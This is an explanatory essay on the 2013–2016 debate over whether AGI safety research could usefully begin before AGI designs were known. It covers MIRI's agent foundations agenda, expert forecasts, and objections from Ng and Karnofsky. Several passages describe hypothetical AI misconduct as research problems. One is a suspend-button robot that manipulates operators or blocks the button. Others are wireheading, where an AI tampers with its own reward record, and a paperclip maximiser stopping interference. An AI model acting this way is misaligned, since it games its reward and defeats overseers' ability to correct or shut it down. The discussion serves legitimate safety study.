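# Was AI safety research worth doing before anyone knew how AGI would be built?

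## The question and who argued about it, 2013–2016

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns present-day systems. Between 2013 and 2016, a small group of researchers, philosophers and charitable funders argued about whether anyone could do useful work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) without knowing how it would be built, and perhaps decades before it existed.

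AGI means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the term as a label then used by a small minority who wanted to pursue general AI directly, while most of their colleagues worked on particular scientific and engineering problems.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Older texts use the terms "Friendly AI" or "goal alignment". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, defines it a little more broadly: an aligned system acts in line with what some chosen party values, and that party can be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. The usual illustration, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that runs a factory and has the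 goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it is capable enough, it has reason to turn the Earth into paperclips and to stop anyone who tries to interfere. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, explains that the problem in such a story is that people gave the machine the wrong goal, not that it misunderstood what they want.

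### AI at the time

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, took off in 2012 after better hardware made it practical. Burden and colleagues list strong image recognition, human-level play in most Atari video games, and victory over a world champion at Go as the advances that followed. Each of these systems did one kind of task. Bostrom, who was among those most worried about what machines might become, wrote in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that they were still "very bad at thinking" outside certain narrow domains.

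The field also did not agree on a route to AGI. Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches on a list might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one choice. No approach was chosen by more than half of the respondents. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, artificial neural networks had 39.6%, and 32.5% chose methods that were still completely unknown. Another 17.8% thought that no method would ever succeed. Müller and Bostrom admit the list was eclectic, so the exact ranking means little, but about a third of the respondents expected undiscovered methods to play a part. In late 2026, the leading systems are large neural networks. They write most of the code at the laboratories that build them and have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while the methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

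### Five premises, two of them in dispute

In May 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander condensed the case for taking AI risk seriously into five steps:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will eventually build human-level AI.
2. Progress will not stop there, and AI will in time go far beyond the human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on whether its goals are aligned with ours.
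4. Research that people can do now would improve the chances of getting alignment right.
5. Since the research can start now, it probably should, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

He put more than 95% confidence in each of the first three steps and about 50% in the last two. Hardly any of his readers seriously challenged the first three, but many doubted the last two and saw no point in worrying yet.

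The first three premises include no dates, so someone who expects AGI in the year 2300 can accept all of them. That helps explain why Alexander could be so confident, but it also means they don't settle what anyone should have done in 2015. Only the last two premises concern timing. If research done so far ahead of AGI is guesswork, the fourth premise is false, and so is the fifth. But a person can accept the fourth, that useful research is possible, and still reject the fifth because they think the research isn't worth doing yet and will be easier or better directed in twenty years.

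GiveWell's doubt took this second form. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so others might do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand, whatever anyone did in 2015. The early efforts would then turn out to be redundant or comparatively inefficient. Showing that early research can produce results does not answer this doubt unless those results would have come too late, or not at all, if everyone had waited.

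### When experts expected human-level AI

How much that doubt matters depends partly on how far off AGI was. The figures quoted most in the debate came from a survey by Müller and Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, who questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They thought the term AGI would tie the questionnaire to one camp, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming no major disruption held science back. The table gives the median answers.

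| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| "Top 100" most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

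The philosopher Toby Ord, also at FHI, cites this as a survey of 174 experts, but the published paper reports 170 replies and counts anyone who belonged to two groups once in each. People who attended the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. They made up 42% of the replies, were committed to the pursuit of general AI, and were the only group with a median that early. The medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, regards the "Top 100" as the sample least open to such bias, since its members were approached based on citation counts, though it includes only 29 people.

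There are other reasons to treat the dates with caution. Müller and Bostrom warn that forecasts of AI tend to place it about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Individual answers also varied widely. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, and 28 respondents answered "never" for a 90% chance. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a larger survey conducted three years afterwards, reports a later median of 2057 on the most similar question, although a change in the definition may account for some of the difference.

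People on different sides of the debate drew different conclusions from the same numbers. Ord concluded from the 50% column that roughly 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk would arrive. GiveWell also pointed to the 10% column, which showed that many of these researchers saw a one-in-ten chance of such machines within about a decade.

### The people and the money

Two organisations did nearly all the work at the start. The older was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to build a "Friendly" AI itself. It later gave up that aim to study the dangers of AI instead, and it took its present name in 2013. Its research relied more on mathematics, formal logic and formal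 philosophy than on machine learning.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides him and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009 and that the chapter on AI kept growing. The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI safety to a wide public. By then FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

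GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. The best figures for the whole field are in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which covers organisations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk of catastrophe from machine superintelligence. These organisations spent about $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. By the end of the period, more than 50 organisations had some programme of this kind, most of them tiny. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind was probably second, with three or four full-time researchers.

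These sums leave out work in mainstream computer science that might also prove relevant, such as methods for verifying that a program meets its specification. They probably also overstate the growth, because the estimate counts $300,000 a year for each industry researcher. A person who left a charity for DeepMind therefore raised the total without adding to the number of researchers.

In 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, to distribute as research grants. The gift was larger than the whole field's spending in any year through 2016. More than 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total. GiveWell took this as a sign that researchers thought there was work to do, though $10 million in grants would have attracted applicants anyway. GiveWell's interest came through the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that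 grew out of it and made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016. The project's two scientific advisers on the question, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, both came from machine learning and found it plausible that some of the proposed research would reduce the risk.

Many leading AI researchers were unimpressed, and the press often quoted them, including Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun said superintelligence was "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not be among his top ten threats to humanity and was a problem for the second half of the century.

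Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, argues that the split was smaller than it looked. He lists prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. He also goes back to the sceptics' longer statements. LeCun, asked to clarify, said that even a remote and unlikely danger warranted thought and precautionary guidelines, but that there was "quite a bit of time". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom headlines presented as reassuring, said that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, until then the director of MIRI, expected human-level AI later than the surveyed experts did. Alexander concludes that the two sides mostly agreed about when human-level AI would arrive but disagreed about when to start preparing.

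He was an advocate and chose his quotations, but he seems to be right about the dates, and the concern at MIRI and FHI did not rest on a belief that AGI was near. The agreement he finds on what to do is weaker. LeCun had in mind ethics panels like those biologists set up before genetic engineering came into wide use, while MIRI wanted mathematicians to work on the problem.

### Three kinds of early work

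"Early safety work" in these arguments can mean at least three things, and people who seemed to disagree were sometimes talking about different ones. The first, which Ord calls "object-level" work, is research aimed directly at a particular risk or technical problem, such as how to design an AI system that has no incentive to prevent its operators from switching it off. The second is field-building, which increases the amount of work others will do later, through recruitment, training, fundraising or academic credibility. The third is course setting, which means finding out which direction an effort should take and moving it there. Ord gives his own essay as an example of course setting, and the FHI survey of experts could count as another.

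In practice, one project often serves several of these purposes. In 2015 Bostrom argued for doing research immediately, both to start on the control problem and to recruit able people who would already be in place when the challenge became clearer. Sandberg considers showing that progress on a topic is possible to be part of field-building, and this requires doing some specific research. A funder could therefore pay for a theorem because it would bring good mathematicians into the field, even while expecting little from the theorem itself.

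These three kinds of work also differ in what would count as success. Specific research has succeeded if people who build or study real systems later use its results, or would have lost time without them. Field-building can succeed even if nobody uses the early results, as long as the recruits stay and do better work afterwards. Course setting has succeeded if it moved people or money away from a worse plan.

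### Four positions

People gave four answers to the question of timing in these years, and some held more than one. MIRI's researchers, with Alexander's support, argued that certain problems of goals and reasoning would arise under almost any design, so theoretical work on them could begin at once. Sceptics replied that useful safety research needs a clear target and real systems to test, and that in 2015 it had neither. Ord thought the early years should go mainly to field-building and course setting, and that most specific research should wait until the danger was closer. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) for more work on the unlikely scenario that human-level AI arrives within 20 years, because only people already around could prepare for it.

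## The case for starting with theory that does not depend on the design

In the summer of 2015, MIRI's new executive director, Nate Soares, explained in the post *MIRI's Approach* how MIRI looked for problems that would arise under almost any design. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had already set out the problems they wanted to study.

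Soares focused on machines whose software people write from scratch, rather than copies of a human brain, though he thought it quite plausible that the first superintelligent systems would come about some other way. He left out politics and international coordination, which he considered important but not MIRI's job. He assumed nothing about the type of software and made no strong claim about when such machines would be built.

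### The selection question and its filters

MIRI found its problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. They might suppose, for instance, that they had unlimited computing power and that the machine's goal was very simple. A problem that remains under both assumptions isn't caused by slow hardware or the complexity of human values. Soares took such a problem as a sign that some basic idea was missing, and he expected that idea, once found, to be useful whatever AGI looked like.

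Soares and Fallenstein then narrowed the list with three criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that people could do productive mathematics on it straight away. It had to be uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it. They left out program verification, although they thought it crucial, because an active community was already studying it. And it had to be critical, meaning that people could not safely hand it to a machine before they had solved it themselves. Computer vision fails this test because a capable automated engineer could improve machine vision even if its own vision was poor at first. But if a machine had reason to deceive its programmers, they could not trust it to remove that reason. The work also had to help more with aligned systems than with AI in general.

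Soares thought the filters were uncontroversial, but people disputed the claim that his question leads to results that help with AI systems "regardless of their architecture". He wrote the rest of the post to defend that claim.

Soares and Fallenstein make a limited claim. They say that most of the work of aligning real systems is difficult or impossible to begin without working designs. They divide a formal understanding of a safe system into two parts: knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve, and knowing why this particular system can be expected to solve it. In their view, researchers could study the first in 2014 but had to wait for the machines before studying the second.

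### Why testing would not be enough

Soares thought extensive testing was essential to safety, but not enough for a machine smarter than the people testing it. He gave the example of a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set out to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own.

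If Bird and Layzell had tested their program only on a simulated board, with just the features they considered relevant, they would have had no warning that it could exploit others. Soares concluded that designers of a very powerful search need to understand why it will produce only acceptable results. The example supports his point about the limits of simulation. But the use of radio waves was discovered by testing a physical circuit, and a mathematical theory can leave out radio waves as easily as a simulation can.

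Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave a different reason for theory in a 2016 talk at Stanford University, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He argued that a vague proposal to combine learning methods is hard to refute, but if its author has to state it for a computer of unlimited power, it becomes simple enough to put on a whiteboard, and others can show that it is wrong. He recalled that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had once proposed that all AGIs should have the single goal of getting better at compressing data about their environment, as science does. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine would do best by building a device that produces encrypted ones and zeros and then reveals the key, because a long and apparently random stream would suddenly compress to almost nothing. He found this flaw without having an AGI to study, and it would affect any machine that pursued that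 goal effectively.

### The diamond machine

Soares's main illustration is a thought experiment in which someone has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the thought experiment assumes that it doesn't matter what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. Soares says nobody knows how to write a program that would do this.

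This is surprising because an unlimited computer makes many other problems easy, at least on paper. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program can learn to answer well as follows:

1. It lists every possible computer program up to some length and treats each one as a hypothesis about how the box works.
2. It discards the hypotheses that contradict what the box has done so far.
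3. It gives the simpler survivors more weight. In the standard version, each extra bit of length halves the weight.
4. It picks the answers that the surviving hypotheses, taken together, predict will score highest.

The procedure is a limited version of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It is useless in practice because the list is far too long, but it shows that people understood in principle how to solve problems where a machine has to earn a high score.

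The procedure runs each of its hypotheses to see what score comes out, but never examines how the score came about. The box with the pictures therefore has to be indestructible. If the program could break it open, the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to do so and set the score to its maximum.

When the goal is diamond, the machine has no score to read. Soares divides its task into three steps, though he admits they would overlap in a real system.

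The machine must first use its sensor readings to build a model of the world. The brute-force method produces hypotheses that predict those readings correctly. One of them may even contain the right physics, but the machine has no way to find the carbon atoms in it. Even if the programmers labelled the atoms, the label would have to remain correct when the machine's model of physics changed. A machine that starts with a model of solid atoms and later discovers protons, electrons and quantum mechanics must still be able to identify which parts of the new model are diamond. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification.

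Next it must predict what would happen under each possible plan. Soares says only that no brute-force method exists for this step either, but the agenda explains why. A program in a given situation will do only one thing, and there was no satisfactory account of what "would happen" if it did something else.

Finally, the machine must rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain and carry out the plan that leads to the best one. This step is trivial with a score, but without one the machine has to look inside each prediction and count the diamond, which the closed boxes make impossible. The programmers could restore the score by having a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine does something useful. The machine would then pursue the reward signal rather than diamond, and Soares doubted that a human with a button could reliably steer a much more intelligent machine.

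He generalized from the example to two kinds of open problem in AI. For some, people know a solution in principle but lack a practical one, and he saw deep learning as a powerful tool for these. For others, no amount of computing power would help because nobody knows what program to write. MIRI chose to work on the second kind.

### Whether unlimited computing misleads

Readers of the post objected to the simplification. The commenter jacob_cannell argued that assuming unlimited computing power can make the right method harder to find, because it tempts people to imagine a machine that projects the whole world far into the future, where the possibilities become unmanageable and no one can say which are good. He pointed out that children begin with a small model of the world and simple wants, and that the two grow together.

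Another commenter thought the diamond problem came partly from how Soares had set it up. An agent with infinite computing power can replace everything it believes with one true description at the level of atoms, and then it has to find diamond again in the new description. A real machine would keep several rough models and switch between them as needed. Its builders would have to connect those models to make AGI work at all, so they would probably solve the problem even if they weren't thinking about safety. If this is right, the problem fails Soares's own test that it should be uncrowded.

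Soares replied to jacob_cannell that he would happily accept a statistical solution and wasn't looking for exact ones. He compared the situation with the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that reasoned from long lists of hand-written rules. Their builders could have concluded that intelligence would always depend on rules of thumb, but then Judea Pearl and others worked out a mathematics of probabilistic networks that replaced a whole class of them. jacob_cannell answered that these networks had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally displaced them nearly everywhere.

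In the same exchange Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected an explanation. He also mentioned that the programmer might not know either, and might call it a big neural network that had trained for a long time. That second answer is closer to the truth for the leading systems of 2026.

### Chess, from Poe to Deep Blue

MIRI relied most on the history of chess to show that a solution in principle is worth having. In the early nineteenth century, the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, toured Europe and America. Edgar Allan Poe argued in his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that it had to be a fraud. He wrote that a calculating machine could work because every step in a calculation follows inevitably from the one before, and gears can imitate that. But "No one move in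 chess necessarily follows any one other", and the opponent's free choices would upset any fixed sequence. Poe considered this close to a mathematical proof that a mind was moving the pieces. He was right that the Turk was a fraud, but wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. It considers every legal move in the current position, then every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from these endings to find the move that leads to the best result it can force. This removes Poe's difficulty, because the machine doesn't need to know which move the opponent will make if it has worked out an answer to every possible one.

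Nobody could run this program. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A computer that checked a million lines of play per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, 46 years after Shannon's paper, and won a full match against him the next year. Deep Blue never searched the whole tree of possible games, but its designers used the idea of such a tree and of searching back through it. In his talk for MIRI, Yudkowsky concluded that "we are confused" when we can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power.

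Charles Babbage, whose calculating machine Poe used as his example, came to the opposite conclusion from Poe. In a passage from his memoirs that Rathbone (1952) reprinted, Babbage judged that his planned Analytical Engine could handle more combinations than even chess requires. He then designed a mechanism for noughts and crosses that would choose between two equally good moves by whether it had won an even or odd number of games. The Spectator's *The Metaphysics of an Automaton* reported in July 1864 that he said automatons could in principle play all games of skill. He greatly underestimated the number of possible chess games, but he did not share Poe's confusion. In 1914, 36 years before Shannon's general method, the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a working machine, which Shannon himself notes, that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king.

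Shannon's circumstances also differed from MIRI's. He wrote for general-purpose computers that already existed or were under construction, and he planned to try a simple strategy on one of them. Most of his paper concerns practical approximations, such as looking a few moves ahead and adding up the value of the pieces. He chose chess partly because the problem was "sharply defined", with exact rules for the moves and for winning, whereas MIRI hoped to produce a sharp definition of the problem for AGI. Chess shows that an idea can be useful decades before anyone has a good working system, but it is weak evidence that people can find the right idea before they know what kind of machine will use it.

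### Turing, Church and Kolmogorov

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church are a better precedent on that point. In the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, they worked out what it means to compute something, and their theory proved useful for machines whose construction they couldn't have foreseen. Soares also cites Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern foundations after mathematicians and philosophers had spent centuries running into paradoxes. Anyone who builds a system to handle uncertainty can use the theory to see when the system will work and when it will fail, even though no AI system is a perfect probabilistic reasoner. Kolmogorov, though, could draw on a long history of games of chance, insurance and scientific measurement, so his work resembles formalizing an old practice more than preparing for an unknown one.

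Soares concludes that people are poor at predicting technology but have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance. However, his examples, Turing, Church, Kolmogorov and Shannon, are famous because their theories worked, and few people remember the foundations that no one built on. To measure a success rate, someone would have to list the attempts before knowing how they ended, and Soares offers no such list. He also adds the condition "when we put sufficient effort into it", which makes the claim hard to test because a defender can always say that a failed project got too little effort.

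Soares and Fallenstein more cautiously say that theory has often come before application, and application has often come before theory. They also give an example of a good theory that missed part of the problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined a universal measure of intelligence, based on how well an agent collects reward across all possible environments. According to Soares, the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start building AGI. But the agents that do best on this measure are likely to be ones that take control of their own reward signal, and the mathematics places the agent outside the world it acts on. These are serious gaps for a safety researcher, and they were easy to miss while the theory was serving its original purpose.

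The precedents therefore show that theory of this kind is possible, but not that it usually works or that it would have come too late if researchers had waited. Once programmers had computers, they might well have found Shannon's tree on their own within a few years.

### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI released the agenda in December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It asks how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to keep such an agent open to correction, and how to give it good goals. These questions lead to six topics:

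- Realistic world-models: how can a machine learn about a world, and pursue goals in it, when the machine is itself a part of that world?
- Decision theory: how can a machine identify its best available action, particularly when others can predict or copy its reasoning?
- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to statements that follow from what it already knows but that it hasn't had time to work out?
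- Reasoning about smarter successors: how can a machine have good grounds to trust a more intelligent version of itself when it can't predict what that version will do?
- Error tolerance: how can people build a machine that lets them correct it or switch it off, although this would usually stop it from achieving its goal?
- Value learning: how can a machine learn what people want from examples, and notice where the examples leave the answer open?

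The error-tolerance topic best shows what the work was like. Yudkowsky presented it at Stanford using a robot that has to fill a cauldron and has a suspend button. The robot scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed the button and 1 for suspending itself if someone has. This scoring rule fails immediately because suspending is easy and a full cauldron is never quite certain. The robot expects a higher score if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to press it itself or provoke its operators into pressing it. If suspending were the riskier option, the robot would have a reason to keep them away from the button.

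The researchers then tried to make the robot indifferent by adding a balancing term, θ, to its score for suspension:

U = U_normal if the button is off, and U_suspend + θ if it is on, where θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend].

Here max E is the highest score the robot can expect from any available action. The term θ makes the two best expected scores equal, so the robot gains nothing by influencing the button. But if the robot disconnects the button, the best score it could get from suspending falls and θ rises to compensate. The robot ends up acting as if nobody would ever press the button, and has no reason to keep the button working or to build helpers that obey it. Further attempts failed in subtler ways, and in 2016 Yudkowsky still described the problem as open.

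Researchers had used algebra to find the flaw in a plausible safety measure years before anyone could build a robot to which it mattered. But the algebra assumes a machine that maximises a numerical score, called a utility function. Yudkowsky defended this assumption by arguing from consistency. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying to travel in circles. An agent advanced enough to avoid all such waste will behave as if it had a consistent utility function, whatever its internal design. MIRI's claim that its work doesn't depend on the design relies largely on this step. A utility function is a reasonable way to describe the agent's behaviour, but that doesn't mean the designers could find the function inside a real machine or add a term like θ to it.

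Some people thought that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory with little special relevance to safety. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that progress on these topics might help people build any kind of intelligent system, but argued that it would make aligned systems much easier to design. MIRI gave the agenda its current title in July 2016, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview*, to distinguish it from a second agenda on advanced machine-learning systems that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel.

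### "Why Start Now?"

In a short section on timing in their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein admit that by starting work early they "inevitably face the risk that it may turn out to be irrelevant". They think making no preparations at all is substantially riskier. Because they have found questions on which progress seems possible, they consider it most responsible to begin at once. They are surer of the need for alignment work than of their own programme, and they call for a large effort whether or not it follows the path they describe.

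They compare preparing early with not preparing. GiveWell's doubt was about whether to prepare early or later, which this passage doesn't address. A better answer comes just before it in the agenda. They argue that ordinary AI research might never produce the theory that safety needs, because a machine can become very capable without it. A flawed way of reasoning about alternatives, or a collection of poorly understood tricks, might be enough to reach superintelligence but not enough to make it safe. If so, waiting alone would not produce the missing theory. This argument leaves open whether people could develop the theory once the design was known, which depends on how much time they would have. It also leaves open whether anyone can develop it without real systems to learn from.

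### Alexander's three problems

Scott Alexander made a separate, less mathematical case in a May 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. Replying to the common claim that nobody could know anything about the design of future AI, he argued that some problems affect such broad classes of minds that a future AI would very probably belong to at least one of those classes. He described three such problems.

One is wireheading. Some patients given a button to stimulate electrodes in the reward centres of their brains have pressed it thousands of times an hour and lost interest in everything else. Alexander argues that any mind which learns by maximising a reward signal has the same weakness once it can reach the signal. An AI told to cure cancer might change its record of how much cancer it has cured, then take over more and more computers to store a larger number. This is the same failure as breaking open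 Soares's box, which Soares derived from a mathematical ideal. Alexander supported it with examples from humans, addictive drugs and a program that raised its own fitness score, though he knew of the program only second-hand and couldn't find the source.

Another problem is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the stakes are infinite. A machine that multiplies probabilities by payoffs will prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of a quadrillion units of value, worth 1,000 on average, to a certain 100. Anyone could then control it with an empty promise or threat if the stakes were high enough. Alexander says greater intelligence doesn't help, because the calculation is correct and the decision rule is at fault. Most people ignore such offers, but nobody can say exactly how. A commenter on Soares's post believed that ordinary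 statistical methods would remove the problem for a machine with finite computing power. If that is right, the problem affects fewer kinds of minds than Alexander thought.

The third is following instructions literally. A machine ordered to bring peace might calculate that the surest way is to destroy all life. As in the paperclip story, the machine may understand what people mean without having that as its goal. Alexander adds that people often don't know what they mean, for example when safety conflicts with freedom.

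He wrote that he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AIs used neither reinforcement learning nor formal mathematical decision-making. He also stressed that people had found these problems without an AGI to examine, even though the problems are not obvious. Each one, he argued, suggests research that could begin at once, such as studying why humans resist Pascal's wager. He wanted researchers to understand the general problems by the time engineers had to deal with them, not to write a conscience in 2015 for a machine built in 2075. He argued that starting late would be dangerous if human-level AI quickly became superintelligent, or if it behaved well only until it was too powerful to stop.

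Alexander used faster-than-light travel as a comparison. Nobody can build a ship that reaches even half the speed of light, but physicists already know that relativity is the main obstacle to going faster than light. If humanity had half-light-speed ships in 2100 and needed to go faster than light by 2120, it would be glad not to have to spend half of those twenty years on basic physics. The comparison is generous to AI safety, because relativity is a precise, well-tested law that applies to every spaceship, while Alexander had three plausible weaknesses that each affect only certain kinds of minds. By his own account, there were few answers in 2015, and they were far more modest than the problems.

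## The case that it was too early: no clear target and no systems to test

Many people agreed that AGI could be dangerous but thought it was too early to do anything about it. Some doubted that anyone could know what to work on. Others thought researchers might pick sensible problems but couldn't tell good answers from bad ones until they had real systems to test. These doubts need different replies, since one can apply without the other. MIRI's work on the suspend button, for instance, had a clear problem but no machine to test solutions on.

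### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the doubt that researchers could yet know what to work on. A user of the online forum LessWrong reposted his 2015 remarks as *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. People may one day colonise Mars, fill it and pollute it, but nobody can do anything productive about that yet. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far off that "I don't know how to productively work on that". He worried more about machines taking people's jobs.

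He later gave a shorter version of the argument in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on Quora, where he pointed out that people hadn't even landed on Mars. He wrote that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough beyond it would come. He also thought that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources.

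Ng made two claims. His guess for when AGI would arrive was far later than the medians of 2040 to 2050 that Müller and Bostrom had collected, and he also said he couldn't see a problem to work on. A reader of the LessWrong post noticed that the usual disputes with MIRI's critics, such as how soon AGI might come and whether an intelligent machine could have any goal at all, didn't address the second claim.

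Scott Alexander's readers made a similar objection, that work on AI risk in 2015 could later look as foolish as trying to prevent hacking in 1945. Hacking is a serious problem that nobody has fully solved, but if Alan Turing had tried to prevent it then, he might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

Alexander, though, wanted only to identify general problems at this stage. The equivalent for Turing would have been a general insight, perhaps that a machine which takes instructions from strangers can receive harmful ones. That would have held up better than the locked box, though it's hard to say how much it would have helped anyone secure a network fifty years later. Alexander also pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned about ten times as much from one fight as people had ever spent on AI risk. This supports a small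 research programme even if the odds of success are poor, but not a large one.

### Facebook before the internet

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, had worked out a more detailed objection several years earlier. In May and June 2011 he discussed the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported it. They published a transcript of their call and the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

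Karnofsky compared designing safety tools for AGI to planning Facebook before anyone used the internet, or even before computers existed. Tallinn accepted that nobody knew when anyone would need the tools, but he put the chance that people would die in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. He compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease, and the work to trying to defuse a bomb. Even if it was a bad time to build the tools, he thought doing nothing would be much worse.

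Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, thought the bomb analogy assumed too much understanding. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people imagined, and the steps they took to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky imagined people who know nothing about bombs while a bomb squad may or may not be on its way. He argued that if they know little enough, they can't think of anything that would help the squad and should put their energy elsewhere. Ord later used the term "nearsightedness" for the fact that people know less about which work will help when a danger is further off.

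Tallinn replied that, given the high stakes, the burden of proof was on anyone who said the institute's work couldn't be useful. But high stakes make work more valuable only if it is useful to begin with, and Karnofsky doubted that the institute's work was.

His other argument applied even if the early theory was correct. In any field, including the study of intelligence itself, he expected a team of people and computers to surpass human ability before a computer could do so alone. People would therefore have much better tools for thinking about AGI before they had AGI, perhaps even a specialised "philosopher AI", and could quickly reproduce everything the institute had found. He thought anyone seeking knowledge useful only once AGI was possible was almost guaranteed to waste their time.

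Tallinn objected that Karnofsky couldn't assume such a team would appear. In his experience, people who built specialised AI systems usually weren't aware of the safety problem. He also gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, which Karnofsky found reasonable. Karnofsky had meant "far" in technology rather than in years, because he expected many revolutionary specialised systems to come first, even if AGI was less than 20 years away. They therefore disagreed more about the order of inventions than about the date. Karnofsky's argument depended on the better tools arriving before AGI, with enough time for people to use them on safety.

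They also had to be able to trust the tools. Karnofsky thought they could, and explained why in a long critique the following year. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, distinguished two kinds of program:

- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result, then shows the user that action and its likely consequences.
- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

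Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and nothing about how it works would lead it to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought that AGI would most likely work this way, since almost all software did, and that such a machine could help people think about safety so well that it would make all earlier theory redundant. He gave a probability of over 90% that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

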